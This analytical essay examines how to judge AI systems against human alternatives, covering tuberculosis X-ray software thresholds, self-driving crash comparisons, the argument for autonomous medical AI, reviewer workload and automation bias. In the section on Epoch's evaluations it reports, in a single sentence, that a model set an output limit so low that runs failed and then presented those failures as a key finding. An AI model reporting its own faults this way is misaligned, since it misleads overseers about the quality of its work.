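WHO's recommendation on tuberculosis software rests partly on the shortage of radiologists. It covers screening, in which a programme looks for tuberculosis among people who have not sought care, and triage, in which a clinic decides what to do next for people who have.

WHO's panel assessed screening and triage separately. Typically, fewer than 5% of people in a screening programme have tuberculosis, compared with 10–20% in triage, and the disease is more likely to be at an early stage in people who are screened. The ethical consequences of missing a disease also differ. Someone who comes to a clinic with a cough needs to know the cause, so a patient who is cleared of tuberculosis should be investigated for other diseases, a part of the radiologist's job that tuberculosis software cannot do.

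The software may replace a human reader only on digital X-rays taken from the front or back. The highest-priority settings in *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026) include community screening, busy outpatient departments and prisons where a shortage of readers limits how many people a programme can screen.

The software gives each X-ray a score, and the programme chooses the threshold above which a person goes for a laboratory test. A lower threshold misses fewer cases but sends more healthy people for tests. WHO tells programmes to set the threshold locally, because the same software at the same threshold performed very differently from one setting to another. Chen and colleagues give several reasons for this, including that scars from earlier tuberculosis can look like active disease. In South Africa, one product at a fixed threshold correctly cleared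 87.3% of people who had never had tuberculosis but only 37.3% of those who had had it before. Scores are also not comparable between products. When researchers in South Africa set 12 products to a threshold of 0.5, the most sensitive caught 89.1% of cases and the least sensitive caught fewer than half. A software update can also change how a threshold performs. After a new version of Lunit's software raised its typical scores, keeping the old threshold cut the share of healthy people it cleared from 45.8% to 23.1%.

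Local conditions also affect how many missed cases a programme can accept. Chen and colleagues describe a large project in the Philippines in which raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 would have increased the estimated share of laboratory tests saved from 24.9% to 41.9%, and the share of cases missed from 4.4% to 10.0%. These are rough estimates, because the project tested few of the people the software had cleared. Still, a programme would have little reason to accept the higher miss rate unless it was running out of test kits, in which case it might have no choice.

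Carnimeo and colleagues describe how a Médecins Sans Frontières programme in Tondo set the threshold at which its X-ray software referred people for a laboratory test. Radiologists in the existing service had referred 224 of 641 people, or 35%. The team ran the software on the same X-rays and found that a threshold of about 27 would have referred the same number. It chose 25 as a precaution. But the laboratory could take only 30 samples a day from a site that screened up to 87 people, and in the first two weeks the software referred 37.5%, slightly more than the laboratory could handle. The team raised the threshold to 28 and, after nearly eight months, to 32. In about a year the programme screened 14,739 people and found 633 cases.

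The method is practical and starts from what people were already getting. However, it matches the number of people the radiologists referred without checking whether the software refers the right ones. The programme found tuberculosis in 4.9% of the people it screened at a threshold of 28 and in 4.2% at a threshold of 32. The higher threshold may have missed some cases, or the truck may have reached groups in which tuberculosis was less common. The team couldn't easily tell which, because people who scored below the threshold and had no symptoms did not routinely get a laboratory test.

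The products have changed, but WHO has kept its recommendation, which is still conditional, in guidelines on tuberculosis and other illnesses that occur with it (WHO, 2025). After an open call to manufacturers, an independent assessment and a review by its advisers, WHO announced in June 2025 that six products met its standard, according to a notice reposted by EATG. Chen and colleagues note that neither the recommendation nor the 2025 statement sets a universal threshold.

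### Options that the comparison leaves out

Comparing AI only with the existing service can make AI look necessary because nobody has considered other options. Susanto, Lyell and colleagues (2026), in *Designing AI tools to advance health equity*, advise health planners to start with the problem and treat AI as one of many possible interventions. Their example is an AI tool that distinguishes two kinds of stroke to help decide who needs an air ambulance. It would do little good in a region without emergency helicopters, where money might be better spent on transport.

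Tuberculosis programmes have several options besides software. WHO allows them to screen people with symptom questions, rapid molecular tests or X-rays. In its latest diagnosis guidelines, WHO also recommends pooling for places with exceptionally few resources, where a laboratory tests several people's sputum together to save money. To help compare such methods, WHO published target profiles in 2025 that set out what a good screening test should achieve, whatever technology it uses.

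Some clinics without a specialist on site can already consult one through telemedicine. *International Telemedicine Program* (Hart, 2026) describes a service in which more than 100 volunteer physicians, mostly in the United States, give written advice to about 1,350 clinicians in Africa. Hart compared the physicians' replies in 50 cases with those of an AI tool called OpenEvidence. The AI listed possible diagnoses in 41 cases and the physicians in 12. The AI also pointed out warning signs in 26 cases, compared with four for the physicians, who tended to concentrate on what the clinic could do. Hart favours using both, but did not measure how patients fared, so the study cannot show which advice was better.

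Abramoff and colleagues reply that these options are less available than they look. Training more specialists takes a lot of time and money. With telemedicine, staff can photograph a patient's retina in the clinic, but the result arrives after the patient has left. Abramoff and colleagues cite earlier research in which only about 30% of such patients completed their care. The AI gives its result during the visit. This reply is strong for eye screening but weaker where the clinician can ask for advice and see the patient again the next day.

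Whether an omitted option belongs in the comparison also depends on who is deciding. The manager of a rural clinic cannot create a training programme for radiologists, so a programme is not an available alternative for the clinic's patients this year. A health ministry can create one, so when it chooses how to spend its budget, it should compare the software with whatever else the same money would buy, over a period long enough for new staff to finish their training.

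People can also overlook the option of using the same AI with a person approving each case. Evidence that software is better than the existing service supports using it, but does not by itself show that it should act alone. In Bangladesh, a specialist could have checked every exam before the patient left. That would have protected the patients whom the AI wrongly cleared, but it would also have used up some of the time saved. The amount would depend on how long each check took, which the trial did not test. The case for autonomy is strongest where nobody is available to check the AI's decisions.

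### When the alternative changes

Adopting an AI system may also make the alternative worse. A ministry that buys X-ray software has less reason to train people to read X-rays, and saving on staff may be part of the reason for buying it. WHO notes that the software's cost-effectiveness depends partly on the availability and salaries of human readers. Suppose a hospital installs the software and doesn't replace its radiologist when she retires. If officials review the software five years later, they will find that without it patients would have no one to read their X-rays. The software will then pass the comparison more easily than when it was installed, even if it has not improved.

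It is unclear how often this happens. In Bangladesh, the three specialists together worked about 15 hours a day with or without the AI, but a trial of 105 clinic days could not show how a hospital would hire over several years. Staff in Tondo found it difficult at first when the software changed their roles, as Carnimeo reported in *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding* in October 2026. The programme also hired two more laboratory technicians and bought two more testing machines to keep up with referrals. These additions improved part of the service when the software arrived, so anyone comparing results before and after might credit the software with gains that came from the extra machines.

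Because a system can erode the alternative it is compared with, officials can record the staff, planned posts and waiting times when they first approve it, and use that record as the baseline at every later review. A shortage that the software helped to cause would then not count in its favour. The objection is also weaker in places that have never had a radiologist, although the software might still discourage a government from hiring one.

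A fixed record of the alternative goes out of date because the alternative can improve for reasons unrelated to AI. In March 2026, WHO (2026) recommended tuberculosis tests that staff can use close to the patient, along with tongue swabs for people who cannot cough up sputum. A comparison drawn up in 2021 would include neither. Health authorities can keep the comparison current by leaving the software out of some districts and tracking results in both groups. *AI-CAD enhances pulmonary TB detection and yield in active case finding* (Frederick, Kubendiran and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-assisted screening in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu with five districts that used conventional methods. Such districts may differ in other ways, and some of the researchers work for the software's maker, but the comparison at least uses a service that was running at the time.

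### Measuring "nothing"

People often say that AI is better than nothing without measuring either the AI or what patients would get without it. Vota supports the claim with studies that compare AI with physicians, including one in which a Microsoft system was four times as accurate. Those studies cannot show what happens in a clinic that has no physician, where patients may see a nurse, buy medicine from a shop or take a bus to the nearest city. Evidence from such places is scarce. Susanto and colleagues cite a review of AI evaluations in clinical settings in which all the studies took place in high-income countries and 91% took place in secondary or tertiary care.

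A system can also be worse than nothing. Someone whose cough gets worse may stay at home because the software cleared them, when without any test they might have gone back to the clinic. The danger is greater for people with HIV, whose tuberculosis can be harder to see on an X-ray. Chen and colleagues report that two products were about 13 percentage points less likely to detect tuberculosis in these patients, and say that a negative score must never delay a laboratory test that a patient otherwise needs. False alarms also do harm if they use up tests that other patients need. Whether scarcity could justify giving people weaker protection against such errors is a question of fairness.

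Supporters of AI can fairly reply that measurement takes time and that people go without care in the meantime. If a district of half a million people has no one who can read an X-ray, officials do not need a precise estimate to know that the existing service is poor. Useful figures can also take little work to collect. The Tondo team took its baseline from five months of records that it already had. People who would refuse the system need evidence as well. A regulator who turns down X-ray software because doctors should read the films ought to find out how many films doctors now read and how long the rest wait.

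## The performance gap: AI alone, people alone, and the two together

Once officials know what people would get without an AI system, they can ask how much better or worse the system would do. The answer depends on whom they compare it with. A hospital could compare the system with its average doctor, its best specialist, a doctor who takes as much care as the law requires, or a doctor who uses the same AI.

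### Choosing the comparator

*In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* summarises a meta-analysis in which Takita and colleagues pooled 83 studies of diagnosis by AI models. On average, the models were right 52.1% of the time. They did about as well as non-expert physicians, differing by 0.6 percentage points, but trailed expert physicians by 15.8 points. The models are several generations old, so these figures are a poor guide to present systems. Still, a hospital could have used the results to approve the AI or to reject it, depending on whether its patients would otherwise have seen non-expert or expert physicians.

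Researchers can also change the result by limiting the resources available to the people they compare with the AI. Vota's example of a Microsoft system that was four times as accurate as physicians comes from a test on 56 difficult cases. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), the physicians in that test had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. This is a reasonable test of what physicians can do from memory, but hospitals don't impose these restrictions.

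The right comparison depends on the decision. For a clinic with no doctor, it is with whatever care the patients now get. Before a hospital stops having a doctor approve each of the AI's decisions, it needs to know whether the AI alone does as well as the doctor and AI together. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the relevant question is whether physicians supported by AI outperform physicians working alone. That is the right comparison for a hospital considering buying an advisory tool, but, like the Kenyan trial, it can't show how the tool would do by itself.

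### Average drivers and careful drivers

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Average drivers would be an easier standard to meet, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. However, the careful and competent driver is a legal concept, close to the test British courts apply in careless driving cases, and nobody publishes a crash rate for drivers who meet it. Regulators who want to apply the standard to crash statistics have to estimate how far below the average that rate would be.

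Most crash comparisons for driverless cars use actual human drivers as the benchmark. One by Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo, appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* and covers 56.7 million miles that the company's cars drove with nobody at the wheel through January 2025. The researchers compared the cars' crashes with human crash rates for the same places and for similar roads and vehicles. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured someone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, where the injury crash rate was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). The cars did not do significantly worse in any of the 11 crash types. An earlier paper by the same team, on 7.1 million miles, reported 0.6 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 2.8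 for human drivers.

These differences are large, but they come from one company in a few American cities, and the company's own staff did the analysis. The human figures are partly estimates, because drivers often don't report minor crashes to the police. Deaths are even harder to compare, because the American death rate is a little over one per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause fewer than one death on average over the distance in the study.

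Waymo has also tested its system against a benchmark closer to the British standard. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2022), in *Collision avoidance effectiveness of an automated driving system*, reconstructed a small set of fatal crashes in simulation. They replaced the driver who had to react to the danger, first with Waymo's system and then with a model of an unimpaired human who always watches the hazard. The system avoided 75% of the crashes and the human model avoided 62.5%. Waymo's system did better, but by much less than the crash statistics might suggest. The simulation covers only responses to someone else's mistake, and a careful driver avoids many crashes by not making mistakes.

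### Staff and freelancers

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports how six models did on tasks from the regular work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results.

In an earlier round, in October, output from the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch would check in an employee's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. At 65% the work still fails, because someone has to find and correct its errors. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models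 it was testing, which would have misled a manager who read only the summary.

The average also understates progress because it leaves out a simple chart-making task. Epoch had dropped the task from the evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and the group now partly automates that step. If evaluators keep removing tasks that models have mastered, the average will cover only the tasks they have not.

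The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, in which human evaluators compare an AI agent's finished freelance project with one by a paid professional. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 16.1% of the 240 projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark began. This is much lower than the 65% in Epoch's October round, partly because the index counts whole projects, so an agent that met two-thirds of the client's requirements on every project could score zero.

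### What an error rate hides

Suppose a doctor and an AI system each make 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases. Most of the doctor's mistakes are unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions, while ten of the AI's are missed heart attacks. Their error rates are equal, but most patients would care which one they got. A single accuracy figure can also combine a large advantage on one measure with a serious disadvantage on another.

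*Quality safety and disparity of an AI chatbot in managing chronic diseases* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu. The researchers trained two healthy people to act as patients, one with unstable angina (a dangerous form of heart pain) and one with asthma. The pair consulted the free version of the chatbot 384 times, using scripts that senior clinicians had checked. The researchers later sent simulated patients with the same two conditions to primary care physicians in the city of Luohe, and tried the cases on two newer models. The physicians had agreed to take part but did not know which diseases were being tested.

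| | ERNIE Bot 3.5 | Physicians in Luohe | ChatGPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 384 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Correct diagnosis | 77.3% | 25.0% | 92.5% | 100% |
| Correct medication | 94.3% | 10.0% | 100% | 100% |
| At least one unnecessary test | 91.9% | 35.0% | 92.5% | 100% |
| At least one inappropriate medication | 57.8% | 20.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |

The AI was far better at diagnosis but far worse at avoiding unnecessary care. An official trying to reduce missed heart disease could use the first row of percentages to argue for the chatbot, while one who had to pay for the tests could use the third to argue against it. The newer models were better at diagnosis but no better at avoiding unnecessary care, so a hospital can't assume an upgrade will improve every measure.

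The scoring explains some of the difference. A consultation counted as correct if at least one of the diagnoses or drugs matched the guidelines, which favours anyone who offers several. ERNIE Bot prescribed an average of 4.09 medications and the physicians 0.65. A physician who sent a patient to hospital without prescribing anything would have scored zero for medication, even if that was sensible. Si and colleagues therefore also counted only the chatbot's first diagnosis and first drug. Its scores fell to 55.5% for diagnosis and 86.2% for medication, still well above the physicians'. They report that the AI's share of unnecessary tests and drugs was also close to the physicians' on this stricter count, but a patient who used the chatbot would receive the whole list.

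The chatbot and the physicians asked for a similar number of tests per consultation (3.09 and 2.78), so the difference in unnecessary tests has more to do with which tests the AI chose than with how many.

An average can also hide differences between patients. Si and colleagues varied the patients' age, sex, wealth, insurance and place of residence while keeping the illness the same. ERNIE Bot diagnosed 82.3% of the 65-year-olds correctly and 72.4% of the 55-year-olds. It prescribed an average of 4.45 medications to patients who said they were well off and 3.73 to those who said they were poor. Many of the drugs were inappropriate, so more medication did not mean better care. The chatbot's results did not differ significantly by sex, residence or household registration. The study covered only two diseases, so it can't establish how common such differences are, but it shows why evaluators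 need to report results for separate groups.

Software also differs from people in that every copy of a system can make the same mistake. Imagine a condition that affects one patient in 1,000, which a tenth of doctors always miss and a particular AI system always misses. In a region with a million patients, the doctors would miss 100 people with the condition and the AI would miss all 1,000. Yet those 900 extra misses would add only 0.09 percentage points to the AI's overall error rate, too little to show up in most evaluations. A patient who went to a second clinic would get the same wrong answer if that clinic used the same software.

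*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* offers some evidence that models repeat themselves in this way. In the study, one language model played a patient and asked another for medical advice, ten times for each combination of scenario and experimental condition. In 26 of 30 combinations, the simulated patient chose the right place to seek care in all ten runs or in none. Real people who consulted the same models varied more. A hospital that tests a model on the same case ten times may therefore learn little more than it would from one test, and needs a wide range of cases instead. However, a developer who finds the fault behind a repeated error may be able to correct it everywhere at once.

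### Emanuel and Khosla's forecast

The most prominent case for taking physicians out of some decisions appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) argue that AI alone is likely to provide better care than either physicians or physicians working with AI. The claim covers five cognitive tasks:

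- getting medically relevant information from the patient;
- drawing up the list of possible diagnoses;
- choosing diagnostic tests;
- prescribing treatment that follows guidelines;
- managing chronic disease.

Emanuel and colleagues start from studies in which AI already equals or beats physicians at these tasks. They expect the gap to widen, because AI is improving quickly while physicians who rely on it may lose their skills. They argue that once AI is consistently better than people at a task, human corrections will tend to make the results worse. They expect superior autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030.

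Ezekiel Emanuel is a bioethicist and former White House health adviser. Co-author Vinod Khosla is an investor with stakes in OpenAI and in Curai Health, an AI primary care company, and co-author Neal Khosla is Curai's chief executive. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile reply, points out that Emanuel is also a venture partner at an investment firm with healthcare holdings. All three could gain if regulators stopped requiring a physician in the loop. That is a reason to look closely at which studies they chose and how they read them, though it doesn't make their argument wrong.

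Medical Economics describes several of those studies. In one, physicians judged Google's AMIE system against other physicians in 159 simulated consultations. They rated AMIE favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint in 97% of cases, and the other physicians in 50%. In another, OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of 302 of those cases. Both gaps are large, but the first study used simulated patients, and in the second somebody had already collected the facts of each case.

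Evidence from real patients is thinner. Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) reports that an AI system at the Cedars-Sinai hospital group gave optimal treatment recommendations in 77.1% of 461 real cases, compared with 67.1% for physicians. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* criticises this comparison because the cases were simple complaints, mostly respiratory or urinary, from virtual urgent care, and the physicians who graded the answers were not blinded. It also notes that the AI made no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low. The AI's score therefore covers only the cases it answered, and a clinic that let it act alone would still need someone to handle the rest.

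A 2023 randomised trial comes closer to testing autonomous care. Patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients on standard care. Some of that gain may have come from frequent contact, since an AI can talk to a patient every day and a physician usually can't. The explanation matters little to patients but more to the general claim, because a faster schedule is not evidence of better medical judgement.

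In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, the physician Sumant Ranji objects that most of this evidence concerns processes rather than patients' health. Ranji recalls that hospitals trying to improve care measured whether staff followed steps they associated with good care, but some of those steps turned out to have little effect. Ranji fears that researchers will repeat the mistake by treating better diagnoses or closer adherence to guidelines as if they were better health, and cites the Kenyan trial, in which AI improved the officers' notes without a significant effect on treatment failure.

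Ranji is right that better processes need not mean better outcomes, but the Kenyan example is a weaker objection to this essay. The officers there were free to ignore the AI and often did, so Emanuel and colleagues could reply that the trial tested the arrangement they criticise. Ranji asks for a comparison in real clinics that measures patients' health, their experience and unintended harm. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations, and that rules on liability, regulation and payment limit tests of AI alone in live care. These rules therefore make it hard to collect the evidence that might justify changing them.

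The American Medical Association takes a firmer position. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), its chief executive, John Whyte, says that physicians have to be in the loop at present and doubts that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. Most patients may well prefer a physician, and a hospital has reason to respect that preference, but it doesn't show that the physician would do better.

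### What a reviewer adds

Two kinds of intervention explain the disagreement about teams. A reviewer may correct an AI's mistake or replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones. The team's error rate is then *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s*, so review reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*.

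Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of an AI's errors and spoils 4% of its correct answers. If the AI gets 200 of 1,000 cases wrong, the reviewer fixes 80 errors and adds 32, which leaves 152. If a better AI gets only 50 wrong, the same reviewer fixes 20 and adds 38, which leaves 68, or 18 more than the AI makes alone. The reviewer now does harm because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to spoil. To reduce the better AI's errors, the reviewer would have to spoil fewer than about 2.1% of its correct answers.

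This supports Emanuel and colleagues' reasoning, but the result depends on the reviewer and the kind of mistake. If the 20 errors the reviewer fixes are missed heart attacks and the 38 new ones are unnecessary blood tests, most hospitals would keep the reviewer. An experiment that counts every error equally would lead to the opposite decision.

Emanuel and colleagues rely on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. People and AI together did better than either alone when the people alone had done better than the AI. When the AI alone had done better, adding a person made the results worse. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) offers a less pessimistic reading. It re-analysed all 74 studies in the meta-analysis and found that most had overlooked ways of helping participants learn from experience. A radiologist who has used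 the same software for two years, and learned which of its answers were wrong, may work better with it than a volunteer who first saw it that morning. That would have to be tested, since two years with the software could also make the radiologist less attentive.

The essay's other main source is a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies. According to Medical Economics, it found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform medical AI alone. This is weaker than the claim that physicians make AI worse. If a team and an AI perform equally well, removing the physician could save a hospital money but would not make patients safer. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that, in the same review, AI generally improved clinicians' performance, though teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Teams also did better when clinicians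 considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. The approval step at A2 on Liu and Liu's ladder is closer to a handover, since the clinician receives an action that is ready to carry out. Poor results from that arrangement would not show that physicians have nothing to contribute.

Newer studies have not settled whether people working with AI outperform AI alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled trials of clinicians working with language models. In the studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians with AI did not always do better. Documentation improved, but factual errors remained common, at roughly 26% to 36%. Wang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care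 Consultations* found no significant difference between physicians with AI and AI alone. The odds ratio was 1.24 in favour of physicians with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.45 to 3.44, so the true difference could be large in either direction.

Physicians helped in one study of written explanations about end-of-life care. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 healthcare professionals rated the medical validity of answers to set scenarios. An estimated 85.4% of AI drafts revised by a physician scored at least 4, compared with 64.6% of answers by physicians alone and 53.3% by AI alone. Emanuel and colleagues' claim applies only where AI is consistently better than physicians, which it was not here, so the result doesn't contradict them. It suggests that a hospital should establish which tasks AI consistently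 does better before it removes physicians from them.

In the randomised trial *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who got a customised AI's opinion first scored 9.9 percentage points higher on diagnosis than clinicians with conventional resources. Those who got it as a second opinion scored 6.8 points higher. These gains are a strong reason to give clinicians the tool, but not a reason to keep a clinician involved where AI could act alone, because they are measured against clinicians without AI rather than AI alone.

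People may add most when their mistakes differ from the AI's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which groups of several people and several AI models gave the most reliable diagnoses, because people could often compensate for the AI's failures, and vice versa. The study used written case descriptions, and few hospitals could assign several doctors to every patient. Still, the finding explains how a doctor who is less accurate than the AI could improve on its diagnoses, since the doctor would not share most of its mistakes, as a second copy of the same model would.

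Almost all of this research measures performance on the task itself. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most of them reported benefits from human-AI teams, but that they usually relied on short-term measures and seldom examined outcomes for patients or health systems. Ranji's objection therefore applies equally to the evidence for keeping physicians in the loop and the evidence for removing them.

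### Replacing one of two radiologists

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening avoids much of this difficulty, because it was large and followed women after their mammograms. Researchers randomised about 106,000 women either to Sweden's usual procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to reading supported by AI (Gommers et al., 2026, *The Lancet*). In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

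The AI therefore replaced the second human reading for most women. A person still did the first reading, and radiologists still decided whom to call back. The comparison was between a team of people and a smaller team of people with AI.

Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, with no more false alarms. In earlier results from the trial, AI had cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. So the researchers also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings and may have been missed at the previous one. These were 12% less common in the AI group. The difference was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that removing the second reading caused screening to miss a larger number of dangerous cancers.

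This trial is better evidence than most of the studies in the *JAMA* essay, but it supports a narrower change. A screening programme with too few radiologists could use it to justify having most mammograms read by one radiologist with AI, but not to justify removing radiologists altogether, because no group of women in the trial had their mammograms read by AI alone.

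## Oversight capacity: whether anyone can catch and correct mistakes

A reviewer who corrects most of an AI system's errors in a quiet clinic may correct few of them in a busy one. Rules on AI often rely on human review. The EU's AI Act requires that people can oversee high-risk systems, and many organisations want a qualified person to check an output before it takes effect. Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on review in places such as patent offices, that these rules assume reviewers can still scrutinise what they approve, however much there is.

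### What a reviewer needs

To correct an error, a reviewer has to see the case while there is time to act, have the information and skill to judge it, be inclined to question the AI's answer, and have the authority and means to stop it. If each condition holds for 90% of errors, independently of the others, the reviewer will correct about 66% of errors. If one condition never holds, the reviewer will correct none, even if the other three always do.

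People can lack the practical authority to overrule an AI system even when their job description grants it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. The doctor has seen the case in time and has the skill to judge it. But overruling the tool means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient and risking liability if the tool turns out to be right. Accepting the flag may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but is probably easier to defend.

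Lists of these conditions vary. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises one by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, who ask that overseers have knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. They don't separately list willingness to question the system, although much of the experimental evidence is about that.

The last column of the table gives a way to check each condition, adapted from tests that *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes for people who supervise AI in software security.

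| Condition | How it might fail | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the case in time | The alert arrives after the pharmacy has dispensed the drug | Compare the time reviewers take, and the length of the queue, with the time available |
| Has the information and skill | The reviewer sees the recommendation but not the blood results | Look for gaps in the decision records, and test the reviewer without the AI |
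| Is inclined to question the AI | The reviewer approves everything out of habit | Slip known errors into the queue, and compare how often the reviewer overrides the AI with how often it is wrong |
| Can stop the action | Only a manager who is off duty can halt the system | Run timed drills |

Ghanem says that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero isn't really reviewing. But overriding the machine doesn't prove that someone is reviewing properly, since they might override the right number of cases but choose the wrong ones. Managers can test reviewers better by planting known errors and counting how many they catch.

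### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a hospital's AI system handles 10,000 cases a day and escalates 8% of them to staff. At six minutes each, those 800 cases take 80 hours to review, or ten people working a full eight-hour day without a break. Six minutes is a reasonable estimate. The review *For the record*, which covers software that writes clinical notes, cites simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes just to edit a draft. If staff had to approve all 10,000 cases at the same rate, the hospital would need 125 reviewers.

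If the volume doubles and the staff do not, 1,600 escalated cases arrive each day and need 160 hours of review, but the team still has 80. The reviewers could spend three minutes on each case instead of six. They could keep to six minutes and let 800 cases a day pile up, leaving a full week's work in the backlog after five days. Or the hospital could change the settings so that the system escalates only 4% of cases, and 800 cases a day that a person would have checked would go ahead without review. Under any of these options, the hospital could still promise in its policy that a person reviews every escalated case.

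Naito expresses the limit as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of cases that need review, *L* is the time each one takes and *C* is the reviewer time available. An organisation may not notice that it has crossed this limit, because it sees only the errors its reviewers catch. Suppose 90 of the original 800 escalated cases contain a real error and reviewers catch 80% of these errors, correcting 72 and missing 18. After the volume doubles there are 180 errors, and if the rushed reviewers catch 40%, they still correct 72 but now miss 108.

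Research on patent examiners provides some evidence that people review less well when they have less time. Naito cites research on examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they could spend on each application. They then searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Their job was similar to checking an AI's work, since they had to make a decision on each file and had less time to make it.

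In Naito's model, if the work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only about 2.6 years. Naito hasn't fitted the model to data and doesn't apply it to hospitals where a fixed medical staff uses AI for diagnosis, because those hospitals control their caseload. The model fits better where anyone can submit work, such as patent offices. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

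Naito proposes capping the amount of work that enters review. A patent office can make applicants wait, and a company can pause its software agents when the queue gets too long. But a clinic that capped its queue to protect its reviewers would turn patients away, which could leave illnesses untreated.

### Evidence on automation bias

Even with enough time, reviewers may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, says the clearest experimental estimate comes from a study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists each rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms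 correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

These are very large effects, but the study used no real AI, and a product that was wrong 30% of the time would probably not stay in clinical use for long. The effect of rarer errors is hard to predict. Radiologists might do less damage overall because they would see fewer bad suggestions, but they might also be less alert to the ones they saw.

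In another simulation, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and that 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error.

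Training doesn't seem to remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

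Part of the difference may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than automation bias, because the comparison group had good advice on all six cases. The trial had no group working without AI to help separate the two effects. But the other group's advice contained errors in only half the cases, so the loss on those cases was probably larger than the average suggests.

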